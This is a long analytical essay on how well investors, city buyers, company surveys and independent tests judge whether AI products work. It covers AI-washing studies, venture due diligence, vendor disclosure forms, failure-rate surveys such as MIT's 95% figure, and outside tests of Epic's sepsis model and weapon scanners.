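Mentioning AI has since become normal for large companies. State of AI's *Fortune 500 Earnings Calls* (2026) cites a count by the data firm FactSet in which 331 of 485 large American companies mentioned AI on their calls for the last quarter of 2025. Shares in the companies that mentioned AI rose 1.5% between the end of the year and 10 March 2026, against 5.6% for the others. The two groups differ in many ways, including their industry, so this doesn't show that mentioning AI now lowers share prices. Only 10% of the companies that discussed AI quantified its effect in specific uses, and 1% quantified its effect on earnings.

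### Who noticed the difference

Some professional investors seem to distinguish companies that employ AI staff from those that only talk about AI. Li used a language model to read fund prospectuses and found 98 funds that invest in AI companies. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's AI staff was associated with about 0.28 more of these funds holding its shares, compared with an average of 0.83 funds per company. The same increase in AI talk was associated with only 0.05 more funds, and with no more funds if the company had no AI staff over the next year. Funds in general also favoured companies with AI staff, but they less clearly penalised those that talked about AI without having the staff.

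The result is weaker for the amount these funds held. The share of a company's value they owned had no statistically significant link to its AI staff. A fund can also learn about a company's hiring from job advertisements, so it can buy shares in companies with AI staff without being able to judge whether the AI works.

Li also tested whether managers have a reason to exaggerate. After ChatGPT's release, companies whose chief executives' wealth depended most on the share price increased their talk about AI by about 0.9 standard deviations more than those whose executives' wealth depended least on it. Their AI staff hardly changed by comparison. According to the poster, companies about to issue new shares talked much more about AI on calls within a week of the issue, and the market rewarded that talk about seven times as much as at other times. Both results fit Stein's theory about managers.

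### The same gap in China

*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* reports a similar study of about 2,300 Chinese listed companies from 2018 to mid-2025, again excluding technology companies. The researchers measured talk by counting AI terms in reports and investor presentations. They then used a language model that can read images to score how far the charts failed to support the text, and raised the talk score accordingly. They measured walk by combining the share of a company's patents that were for inventions, its spending on software and data, and the share of pay that went to technical staff.

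When a company talked more about AI than usual, its later investment did not rise. Investment fell slightly in companies that had difficulty raising money. Companies that talked most while investing little had often done the same with blockchain and the metaverse in earlier years, so some managers may follow each fashion.

Share prices rose by about 1.2% around the announcement for each standard deviation increase in talk about AI. After 180 days that effect was no longer reliable, and companies that talked a lot about AI but invested little in it had lost a good deal of value.

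Institutions that make frequent trades bought shares in companies that talked a lot about AI. Long-term institutions, such as social security funds, held larger stakes in companies that invested in AI and smaller stakes in those that only talked about it. The researchers attribute this to site visits, but their regressions do not include the number of visits, so the explanation is untested. Long-term investors may have relied on published accounts instead.

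### How good the measures are

Li's measure of walk shows whether a company employs AI specialists, so it can miss useful AI. A manufacturer that buys excellent AI invoice software but employs no AI specialists has no walk by this measure. Li reduces this problem by leaving out talk about AI that other companies supply. The measure also relies on résumés, which employees write themselves. They may add "generative AI" to a job description for the same reason a company adds it to a presentation.

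The Chinese measure of walk is not specific to AI. A carmaker that patents batteries and pays its engineers well would score highly without using any AI. The finding that talk does not predict walk may therefore mean only that companies don't increase their general technical spending after talking about AI.

The study classes 12.4% of its observations as AI washing, meaning that talk was in the top 30% of the industry and investment over the next year was in the bottom half. If talk and investment were unrelated, about 15% of observations would fall into that group by chance (0.30 × 0.50). The 12.4% figure therefore does not show how common deception is.

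Both studies identify empty talk partly by what the company did the following year, which investors could not have known at the time. This also makes the later share price falls harder to interpret. A company whose business gets worse may cancel its AI project, and its shares would then fall because of the business rather than because investors discovered an exaggeration.

Language models can score tens of thousands of documents, but the scores depend on the wording, not on whether the claims are true. Li told ChatGPT to answer from the passage alone, so its answers could only reflect what managers claimed. The Chinese researchers compared their model's scores with people's scores on 500 documents and found a correlation of 0.81, which means the two mostly ranked documents in the same order. But their scoring rule treats a chart with specific performance figures as a sign of honesty and a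 stock picture as a sign of exaggeration. It would therefore favor a company that invents its accuracy figures over an honest one that uses stock pictures.

The more basic limit is that neither study tested a product. Both measure how investors value companies that claim to use AI, but a company can employ many AI specialists and still make software that does not work.

### Dot-com names

Investors also rewarded a fashionable label during the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that changed to dotcom names in that period. Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares rose about 74% more than expected. The gain was similar regardless of how much business the company did on the internet.

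On average, the shares did not fall back in the months after the announcement. Investors who bought for the name alone could therefore have thought they were right, at least until the crash of 2000. A price can stay too high as long as other buyers make the same mistake. Rau describes hot markets as ones where investors buy companies with even a vague connection to the fashionable industry.

The AI talk that Li measured had a much smaller effect, a gain of 0.25% compared with 74%. Extreme cases still occur. According to Dhanorkar (2026), shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced a vague turn to AI in April 2026, with plans to rename itself NewBird AI. But changing a company's name and business is a much bigger announcement than mentioning AI on a call, and Allbirds is one case that made the news because the rise was so large.

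### How many hours investors spend checking

Venture investors can meet a company's staff and ask to see the product. Investors told Gompers and colleagues that they spent 118 hours on due diligence per deal, which is about two weeks of one person's time at the 55-hour week they also reported. These answers may be too flattering, since the median respondent claimed to be in the top quarter of funds by performance and only one in ten said they analysed their past investment decisions with numbers.

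Fu and Taylor (2024), in *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital*, measured some of those hours using anonymous location data from mobile phones near the offices of investors and start-ups. They assumed a phone belonged to an investor's employee if it appeared near the investor's office on at least five working days a month in two months. They counted a possible meeting if that phone spent at least ten minutes within 200 metres of a start-up's office. They did the same for start-up employees who visited investors, and added up the hours over the 18 months before each deal.

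Their sample has about 22,000 American deals from 2018 to January 2023, but the phone location data picked up a meeting in only 1,015 of them. Some investors do invest without meeting the company, but the method also misses video calls, meetings in restaurants and meetings where phones were off. In deals with detected meetings, the meetings lasted an average of 32 hours in total per deal, with a median of just over four. The average is 27% of the 118 hours in the survey. The 32-hour and 118-hour figures could both be right, because the survey also covers calls to references, financial modelling and other work that a phone's location cannot reveal.

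Among the deals with a recorded meeting, investors spent less time when checking was more costly:

| Change | Fall in meeting hours |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation more deals than usual in the sector | 15% to 34% |
| Twice as many rival investors meeting the start-up each month | 13% |
| Twice as many deals per investment employee | 22% |
| Twice the distance between the offices | 35% |

The figure for rival investors is the least certain. When Fu and Taylor replaced distance with the investor's workload, the effect of rivals shrank by about three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. The figure for distance probably overstates the loss, since investors may hold a video call instead of making a long journey.

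Meeting hours followed a similar pattern over time. They were lowest from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2022, after the number of deals had jumped, and rose again once the market cooled. Fu and Taylor quote the investment firm TDK Ventures, which reported that the hedge fund Tiger Global closed 354 venture deals in 2021 and sometimes offered terms within 48 hours. An investor who spends a month checking a popular start-up may lose the deal to a faster competitor.

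None of this proves that competition causes investors to check less, and the data end just as the generative AI boom began. If the pattern has continued, investors are probably checking popular AI start-ups less than they would in a quieter market. But Prof G Media (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received 53% of all venture money in the first half of 2026, while the share going to deals under $100 million fell from 44% to 12.5% in two years. Fu and Taylor measured how hot a sector was by its number of deals, and a boom in which two companies get most of the money may leave a small invoice-software start-up with few competing investors.

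### What fewer checks cost

Fu and Taylor built a simple model of what investors lose by checking less. An investor starts with a rough idea of how good a start-up is, and due diligence makes it more precise. In the model, the spread of results across deals is

variance = 1/(ν + τ)

where ν is the precision of the investor's first idea and τ is the precision that due diligence adds. If both equal 1, the variance is 0.5. Doubling τ lowers it to 0.33. The average result does not depend on τ, because an investor who checks less invests too much in some companies and too little in others, and is still right on average.

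To test this, Fu and Taylor took the rise in a start-up's value up to its next funding round and divided it by the amount invested. In nearly every version of the analysis, results varied more among investors who had spent fewer hours in meetings. Most versions showed no link between hours and average results, and in the others the less-checked deals did slightly better.

This suggests that hurried investors make more errors in both directions. It does not support the idea that they systematically overestimate start-ups. It is also evidence against a strong winner's curse, which should make investors with less precise estimates overpay by more when they win a deal.

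The test measures success by the price the next investors pay, which is a weakness. If everyone is too optimistic about AI, a start-up whose product does not work will look like a success until investors stop paying. The main analysis also left out start-ups that never raised another round, but Fu and Taylor got similar results when they counted the older ones as worthless.

By one estimate, doubling the hours of due diligence would add value equal to about 6% of the amount invested. On a typical early deal of $3 million, that is $180,000 for 118 more hours of work, or about $1,525 an hour. Under other reasonable assumptions, the gain ranges from 2.5% to nearly 20%. Investors may still be right not to do the extra work if their time is worth more than the hourly gain or the delay would lose them the deal.

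The 6% is an average across all kinds of checks, so it is weak evidence about technical due diligence. The phone data can't distinguish an hour spent testing invoice software on new invoices from an hour spent discussing the founder's sales plan.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Shares linked to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Only the worry about returns has much to do with whether AI products work.

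The studies of talk and walk cannot explain such a fall, because they subtract the whole market's movement from each company's returns. If investors had overpriced all companies equally, the studies would not have detected it.

A share price can fall a long way without any change in the product. If a company's profits grow at a steady rate g, and investors want a return of r, the company is worth

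value = next year's profit/(r − g)

With r at 8% and g at 4%, the company is worth 25 times next year's profit. If investors become more nervous and want a 9% return, it is worth 20 times, a fall of 20%, even though its software reads as many invoices as before. Prices can also rise without any change in the product, so the earlier boom in AI shares was not evidence that the products worked.

Buyers could learn something about products from the price falls if companies whose products had failed for customers lost more value than similar companies whose products had worked, but an index of chip makers cannot show whether they did.

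## Interviews and surveys: what buyers know and what they got

Share prices are little evidence of whether AI products work for their buyers, so researchers and consultancies have asked the buyers. Interviews with public officials show in detail what buyers know when they sign a contract. Surveys of companies are much larger and have produced some striking figures, such as 95% of companies getting no return on generative AI, but most of these figures measure something narrower than the headlines suggest.

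### What city staff ask before they buy

Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). Most worked in IT or innovation departments, so they probably knew more about AI than the average official who buys software. All seven cities were using AI from vendors, and five lacked the capacity to build their own.

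Many of the employees, particularly in smaller cities, were unsure "what questions to ask" a vendor. They learned a good deal from sales representatives, whose demonstrations were close to sales pitches and had "significant sway" over what cities thought AI could do. Vendors often left out basic information unless asked. One participant's team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might make things up. The participant said inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

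That is one person's account of one purchase, so it can't show how common the omission is. It probably happened because city IT staff check new software for security, ease of use and fit with existing systems, but don't usually ask whether it works. They assume that software does what its programmers intended, which is a much less safe assumption for AI.

Cities also commit to products early. In a competitive purchase at one city, ten employees score the written proposals, the top three vendors give live demonstrations, and the city must sign a contract before its staff can use the product. Three participants regretted how they had negotiated a contract because they discovered the system's harms only after it was in use. Another city was struggling to reach its vendor when it found that its contract allowed five support calls.

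Some buyers know what to ask but can't judge the answer. A privacy specialist whom the researchers call Jennifer said that her department asks vendors for statistics such as R-squared, which measures how closely a model's predictions follow the real figures, but can't tell whether the results are good. Such figures can easily mislead buyers. If one invoice in 100 is fraudulent, a fraud detector that is right 99% of the time is no more accurate than a program that never flags anything.

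Some vendors refused to answer, usually claiming that the information was their intellectual property. Whether the purchase went ahead then depended on who had the authority to stop it. Rebecca, an IT director in a city where every AI purchase had to pass a review, turned down a product when the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, so better technical knowledge would not have helped much. Many purchases there went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

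Once a product was in use, vendors often provided no evaluations, so cities seldom learned how well it worked. One city bought a gunshot detection system whose vendor offered neither results nor advice on how to measure them, so the staff invented their own metrics. Another official, Hugo, liked running evaluations because vendors report selectively. But at least seven of the 19 participants thought checking performance was the vendor's job, and a vendor has little reason to publish bad results. In a better experience, one vendor openly described the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city wrote its rules to keep them out of places where they were inaccurate.

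Johnson and colleagues found participants through their own contacts, and large cities are overrepresented. Participants from the smaller cities felt less prepared, so the typical American city may know less than these seven. The interviews are also more than two years old, and three of the cities had already begun to change how they buy AI.

### The form that vendors fill in

Some cities have tried to get better answers by standardising the questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote an AI FactSheet with 23 open questions for vendors. The questions cover the product's purpose, training data, testing and performance. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used it.

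For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers scored each form from 1 to 3 on how much it disclosed, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on that. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images", and another that it had collected the data with "proprietary methods".

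Twenty-one forms gave no performance results. Of these, 18 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. The vendors that did give numbers rarely described the test. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without saying how hard the questions were or who marked the answers. None of the 39 vendors reported a result on a public test set, so a buyer could not compare two products even when both vendors gave figures.

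When asked about performance, some vendors cited business results, such as a 70% to 90% cut in the time it takes to write a report. These are closer to what a buyer wants to know, but people get time savings wrong when they estimate their own, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

### Why vendors treat the form as marketing

The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable register, so a form may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Vendors must fill in the form to join the coalition, but that requirement gives them no particular reason to fill it in well. Reviewers mainly check that the answers are complete, not that they are accurate.

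Vendors also worry about who else will read their answers. American public records laws can force governments to release documents, and one vendor feared that anything on the form could reach a competitor. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge".

Some vendors can't answer because they don't know. Many build their products on models from companies such as OpenAI, which do not tell them what data went into the models.

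These reasons explain the missing information about training data better than the missing information about performance. The invoice company can measure how many invoices its software reads correctly without knowing how OpenAI trained the underlying model, and it can publish the number without revealing its methods. A vendor that leaves the number out has probably not run a proper test, did not like the result, or has learned that customers don't insist on seeing it.

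Economic theory suggests that vendors should disclose more than this. Suppose three vendors' products read 95%, 85% and 75% of invoices correctly, and buyers know these figures but not which vendor each belongs to. If no vendor publishes its figure, buyers assume 85%, the average, for each product. The best vendor then gains by publishing its 95%. Buyers now assume that the remaining two average 80%, so the vendor with 85% publishes too, and buyers can infer that the last vendor's figure is 75%.

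The argument holds only if buyers treat a vendor's silence as bad news and can trust and understand the numbers. Jennifer's department asked for the numbers but could not interpret them. If most buyers are in that position, publishing makes no difference to vendors, whether their numbers are good or bad.

Some buyers do not want the technical detail. Kuehnert and colleagues quote a finance specialist in a small city who did not care how the AI worked and wanted to know "how does it solve the problem?" That is sensible, because a buyer can find out whether software reads the city's invoices correctly without knowing anything about neural networks. Three of the four questions about feasibility also concern results rather than how the software works. But the completed forms rarely contained good evidence of results either.

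When the form is inadequate, agencies often rely on certificates, such as those for the security standard SOC 2. These can show that a vendor protects its customers' data, but not that its product gives accurate answers.

The forms show what vendors disclosed, not how good their products were, because a vendor with an excellent product may fill in the form poorly. Kuehnert and colleagues volunteered in the coalition while they studied it, which may have made them kinder to the form. They see it as a useful way to start a conversation with a vendor and recommend combining it with tests and audits. The 39 vendors had chosen to join a scheme for openness, so other vendors may well disclose less.

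### Sellers judge their customers too

Vendors also decide whom to sell to. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023), a military lawyer, surveyed decision-makers at AI firms about the US Department of Defense as a customer, then interviewed some of them about their reasons. He found that the firms considered the department an attractive customer despite its contract rules. They preferred contracts that they could negotiate, sign quickly and adjust as the work went on, and they disliked fixed requirements and regulations that commercial customers don't have.

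A fixed requirement states, before the purchase, what the product must do. A buyer who can't judge AI will find it hard to write one. The team that bought the chatbot, for example, would not have thought to set a limit on wrong answers. By working in stages, starting with a prototype, such a buyer could discover the problem before paying for the whole system.

Flexible contracts can also help a weak vendor. If the invoice company agrees to read 95% of invoices and manages 80%, the customer can show that it broke the contract. But if the two sides revise the goal as they go, a vendor who knows more than the customer can steer it towards whatever the software does well. Bowne asked the sellers what they liked, so the thesis can't show which kind of contract gets buyers a working product.

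Rules meant to protect public buyers could also leave them with a weaker choice of vendors than companies have. Vendors with plenty of commercial customers can avoid a slow and demanding buyer, while those that nobody else wants may put up with the paperwork. Bowne's finding that firms were attracted to the department despite its rules is some evidence against this, at least for defence. But the thesis dates from February 2023, and both the firms and their products have changed a great deal since.

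### What the company surveys count

Companies have less paperwork than cities, and most of the evidence about them comes from surveys of their managers. In October 2026 Gartner said that 97% of organisations could not reach the cost savings they wanted from AI "through productivity alone" (Gibson, *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI*, 2026). TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) soon changed the claim. Its headline implied that the other 97% were saving nothing, and its first paragraph described the 3% as exceeding their targets.

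The versions differ a good deal. A company that hoped AI would cut its invoice-handling costs by 30%, but got a 20% cut, would be counted in Gartner's 97% even though the software saved it money. Neither article gives the number of organisations Gartner surveyed.

A month later Stoller (2026), in *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix to true AI*, reported an unrelated 3% figure. The AI-Driven Enterprise (AIDE) Institute looked at nearly 17,000 AI projects at companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms and found a reported financial result, such as lower costs or new revenue, for 3% of them. TechSpot also mentions a survey by the consultancy PwC and the MIT report behind the 95% figure. Two more of Gartner's figures come from a survey of IT managers (Gartner (2026)) and a survey of chief information officers, which Gibson (2026) describes in *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes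 to AI*.

| Headline figure | Source of the answers | Measure of success | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% get no return (2025) | Interviews at 52 organisations, 153 survey answers and about 300 public projects | A lasting effect on productivity or profit | MIT's NANDA project |
| 56% see no benefit (January 2026) | 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries | Any gain in costs or revenue | PwC |
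| 28% of AI uses succeed (April 2026) | 782 managers of IT infrastructure | Full success and the expected return | Gartner |
| 13% get major value (October 2026) | Chief information officers | "Significant or transformational" value | Gartner, in Gibson |
| 3% reach their savings goal (October 2026) | Not stated | The savings the organisation wanted, from productivity alone | Gartner, in Gibson |
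| 3% of projects have a financial result (November 2026) | Nearly 17,000 projects at S&P 500 companies | A reported saving or new revenue | AIDE Institute |

Reported success rates range from 3% to as much as 44%, and much of the difference comes from how the publishers defined success. PwC counted any gain, while Gartner's 3% includes only organisations that met their own targets. By Gartner's definition, a company with a modest target could succeed while one that saved more money but had set a higher target failed.

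AIDE's 3% figure depends on what companies choose to report, so it probably misses many real savings and may include some exaggerated ones. A project counts as having no financial result if the company keeps the saving to itself or only started the project last month. Reported successes also need checking, because they can come from the company selling the product. Stoller's example is the pizza chain Domino's, which now spends $20 to $30 a week on AI agents that track competitors' prices, where it used to pay consultants thousands of dollars a month. Those figures come from Brainbase Labs, which runs the agents.

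AIDE also counted 479 projects that named Anthropic or its model Claude. About 2.5% of them, or 12 projects, reported a financial result, compared with 14 at the overall rate. That difference is too small to support any conclusion about Claude.

Some companies don't know enough about their AI spending to calculate a return. Gibson (2026) reports in *Businesses still battle to scale AI* that Gartner surveyed 1,303 people between January and April 2026, and about 11% of organisations did not know what the respondent's own department had spent on AI in 2025. TechInformed, a technology news site, points out that one of Gartner's releases does not define how large a gain must be to count as a positive return.

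### MIT's 95%

The most famous of these figures comes from a report by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the report, about 60% of organisations had looked into buying or building an AI tool for a particular task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a lasting effect. One in four of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. Newspapers often wrongly summarised the result as "95% of AI pilots fail", but the 95% includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot.

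General chatbots such as ChatGPT did much better in the same report, with about 40% of organisations putting one into use. Success was judged by what users or managers said about the tool, not by the companies' financial accounts.

Even a failure rate of three pilots in four is less alarming than it sounds, because a pilot is a test and some tests should fail. If a company spends £10,000 on a pilot and finds that a £200,000 product can't read its invoices, it has saved £190,000, but a survey would count the pilot as a failure. A company that buys without a pilot and never measures the results might not appear in the figures at all.

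NANDA develops technology that lets AI agents work together, and the report recommended tools that learn from feedback and act as agents. PwC and Gartner have similar interests because they sell advice to companies, and a finding that companies are using AI badly helps them sell it. Some of the cities in Johnson and colleagues' study hired consultants from firms such as Gartner to help them with AI. Gartner presented its 97% at a conference for heads of human resources (HR), and the remedies it proposed were for HR to carry out. These interests don't make the figures false, but they are a reason to be wary of the explanations published with the figures.

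### What buyers had expected

Disappointed buyers may have expected too much. About three quarters of board members expect AI to deliver productivity and cost savings, according to Gartner's October figures. In a survey of people who manage marketing software, Gartner (2025) found that 89% of those trying or using AI agents expected significant benefits. But 45% of those with agents in pilots or in use said their vendors' agents did not deliver the promised business performance. In March, Gartner (2026) reported that 45% of managers said AI had improved their team's work as much as they had expected.

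This is fairly good evidence that many buyers expected more than they got. Most of the questions were about business performance, so it is better evidence about money than about technology. A manager may correctly expect the software to read nine invoices in ten but wrongly expect this to cut costs. Respondents also had to compare results with expectations they may have misremembered, and disappointed buyers may blame a salesperson for hopes that came from another source.

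Yet 85% of companies told Gartner that they plan to spend more on AI next year, and 38% were already over budget. Some may be afraid of missing out. Others may expect the next version to work, as has often happened with AI, or may be getting benefits that the surveys don't measure.

### Infeasible products or poor adoption

Observers agree that many companies have seen little financial return from AI, but they disagree about the cause. Some say the products can't do what their vendors promised. Others say the products work, but companies choose the wrong ones, fail to fit them into their work, or judge them too early.

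Most of the survey publishers favour the second view. Paul Cheek, who runs the AIDE Institute, blames uneven adoption. He says engineers have built AI into their work, while departments such as legal and finance lag behind and slow everyone down. The IT managers Gartner surveyed credited their successes mainly to fitting AI into existing systems and to support from senior executives. In a survey of 1,973 managers, Gartner (2025) found that business units that redesigned their work around AI were twice as likely to exceed their revenue goals as those that only handed out the tools.

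The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The 77% of IT managers who had at least one success to explain may not have done anything unusual. If each use of AI had an independent 28% chance of success, a manager would have a 73% chance of at least one success after trying four uses, and an 81% chance after trying five. People also tend to credit success to their own efforts. To learn whether integration matters, Gartner would need to know how well the managers integrated the uses that failed. The revenue comparison has a similar problem, since a unit that is already doing well has more time and money to redesign its work.

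Employees report more benefit from AI than HR leaders do. 88% of HR leaders told Gartner (2025) that their organisations had seen no significant business value from AI tools. In a July 2025 survey of 2,986 employees, 62% said that AI had saved them time, and those in jobs well suited to AI estimated that it saved them an average of 1.5 hours a day.

Both could be right if the product saves time that the company has not yet turned into money. When ten invoice clerks each save an hour and a half a day, the company gains 15 hours a day, almost the work of two people. But it still pays ten salaries, so the saving does not appear in its accounts unless it employs fewer clerks or gives them something valuable to do. Gartner's 2026 survey of 1,865 employees found that only 21% of the time AI freed up went into more innovative work.

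However, the argument relies on workers' own estimates of time saved, and the programmers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI had saved them any. Part of the value may be missing because workers didn't save as much time as they reported.

The evidence for the first view is also mixed. The most direct evidence comes from the 45% of marketing managers who found their vendors' agents disappointing, because they were judging the vendor's promise. But half of all the managers in the same survey said that their own organisation lacked the technology and data that agents need. When an agent fails in such an organisation, the vendor blames the customer's data and the customer blames the agent, and both may be right.

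Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "feasible" means. Feasibility depends on the customer's conditions and on cost. A product that works only with tidy records is not feasible for a customer with untidy ones, unless tidying them is worth the money. The vendor can still be at fault for not mentioning the requirement, and the customer for not asking.

Survey results also depend on when buyers are asked. Suppose invoice software costs £20,000 a year and saves £60,000 a year, but the company first has to spend £100,000 on cleaning up its supplier records. After one year it has lost £60,000, and a survey would record a failure. It breaks even after two and a half years and is £20,000 ahead after three. If the contract had ended after two years, the company would have lost £20,000.

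According to Gartner, companies have started many more AI projects over the past two years, but still only about one in five succeeds. If weak technology were the main cause of failure, that share should have risen, because AI has improved quickly. That favours the adoption view, unless companies responded to better models by attempting harder tasks, which is quite likely.

### What the people who build AI blamed

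In 2024 the American research institute RAND published interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. They gave five main reasons. Managers misunderstood the problem they wanted to solve or failed to explain it. Companies lacked suitable data, cared more about using the newest technology than about solving the problem, or lacked the systems to manage data and put models to work. Some problems were too difficult for AI.

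Only the last of these is about what AI can do, and four are about the buyer or employer. But the engineers had a reason to blame the buyer or employer, since they were explaining why projects that they and their colleagues had built failed. The interviews were also mostly about projects that predate the current generation of models. Some tasks that were too difficult in 2023 are now easy, while unclear goals and bad data are still as much of a problem.

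People also often cite RAND for the claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail. Its report took that number from other people's estimates, not from its interviews.

### Questions that could separate the explanations

An overall failure rate can't settle the dispute, because different situations can produce the same rate. Suppose 20 companies buy the same invoice software. Ten have clean supplier records, and two of them fail with it. The other ten have messy records, and nine of them fail. The overall failure rate is 55%. It would also be 55% if the software were erratic and failed that often whether the records were clean or messy. Better preparation would reduce failures in the first situation but not in the second, which calls for a better product.

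Surveys could tell these apart by asking about particular products and what happened to them. Apart from AIDE's count for Claude, the headline figures combine all products.

| Question for the buyer | Points to the product | Points to adoption or timing |
|---|---|---|
| What share of your own cases did it get right, and who counted? | Too few, by the buyer's count | Enough, by the buyer's count |
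| Has another customer got it to do the same task? | No, or only with the vendor's staff helping | Yes, with similar cases |
| Did staff use it as the vendor advised? | Yes, and it still failed | No, or only for a few weeks |
| How much time did it save, and how did you measure that? | None, once checking is included | Some, but the company did not use it |
| How long after installation did you judge the return? | After the set-up work was finished | Before it was finished |

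Gartner could use its existing survey of marketing managers to test whether disappointment with AI agents comes from organisations not being ready for them. It could compare managers who said their organisation was ready with those who said it was not. If 45% of both groups were disappointed, readiness would not explain much, and the agents would more likely be the problem. If nearly all the disappointed managers came from unready organisations, the readiness explanation would have much more support. But a manager whose project failed might call the organisation unready afterwards to explain the failure, so it would be better to ask about readiness and expected returns before the project starts.

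Answers also depend on who is asked. When results are poor, a manager who chose the product has a reason to blame the staff, who have their own reason to blame the product if they dislike it. The clerk who corrects the invoices knows the error rate, and the finance director knows whether salary costs fell. Researchers would learn more by asking both about the same product at the same company than by polling thousands more chief executives.

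## Independent tests of AI products already in use

A researcher who counts a product's errors does not have to rely on what managers remember about it. External validation results for products already on sale have ranged from very poor to very good.

### Why the test comes after the sale

Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model before its best-known outside test appeared in 2021. Epic released a second version in 2022, and the first outside test of that version across several health systems came out in February 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their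 own patients.

Independent tests come late partly because outsiders don't have access to the product. Epic's model runs inside a hospital's record system, so only a customer can try it on real patients. Some mistakes also take years to discover, such as a cancer that a scan missed. And a hospital that runs a careful test pays the whole cost, while every other hospital can read the result for free.

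### What "90% detection" leaves out

Suppose 10,000 people pass through a weapon scanner and 10 of them carry a weapon. If the scanner catches 90% of the weapons and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it flags 9 armed people and about 500 of the 9,990 unarmed people. Less than 2% of its alarms are correct.

The vendor can truthfully advertise 90% detection. That figure is the chance of an alarm when somebody has a weapon. The guards need to know the chance of a weapon when there is an alarm, which also depends on how many people carry one:

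share of alarms that are right = pd/(pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of people who carry a weapon (the base rate), d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. If one person in ten carried a weapon, 67% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. In a demonstration where half the volunteers carry one, about 95% of its alarms would be correct.

When weapons are rare, the false alarm rate matters most to the buyer. If 10 of 10,000 people scanned carry weapons, raising detection from 90% to 100% would catch one more weapon, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would spare the guards about 400 searches. For half of the alarms to be right at 90% detection, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 9 of the 10,000 people.

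The scanner can be useful even though most of its alarms are false. If each search takes a minute, the guards spend eight and a half hours to find nine weapons, which a school might consider worthwhile. The same results would be terrible if each alarm led to an arrest.

### Three products, claimed and measured

The table compares vendors' claims with outsiders' measurements. Epic's claims use a score called AUROC, which is the chance that the model rates a random patient who develops sepsis as higher risk than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

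| Product and test | Claim | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 (2021) | AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63, with 33% of cases caught and 12% of alerts right |
| Epic sepsis model, version 2 (2026) | AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92, with 13% to 26% of alerts right when set to catch 60% of cases |
| Evolv weapon scanners (2024) | Detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns in 2,749 scans |
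| Geolitica crime predictions (2023) | Predict twice as much crime as police analysts | 10% of crimes predicted, and under 0.5% of predictions right |

Three of the four rows are out of date. Geolitica has closed, the Evolv figures are two years old, and Epic has replaced its first model, although more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one in August 2025. None of the products is built on a language model.

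### Epic's sepsis model

Researchers at the University of Michigan ran the 2021 test on their own hospital's records. According to a summary by the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, they examined 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those cases. It sent alerts in 18% of all stays, or about 6,900, of which 843 involved sepsis. An alert therefore raised the probability that a patient had sepsis only from 7% to 12%.

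Epic disputed the study, saying the model would probably have caught 183 patients who would otherwise have been missed, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is about one such patient for every 38 alerts, which a hospital with enough nurses might accept.

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures arises because Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, while the researchers used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis but that its definition is not the one that matters to patients. A hospital director comparing the two scores could not have known about this difference without asking how each side identified cases.

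The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by repeating the doctor's judgment. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2024) later suspected this was happening. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several outside tests. Some of that spread came from differences between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

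Epic's second version uses the international consensus definition of sepsis and a different kind of model, which each hospital can retrain on its own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it across 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It performed as well as Epic claimed or better, and it outperformed the first version at every site, even when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

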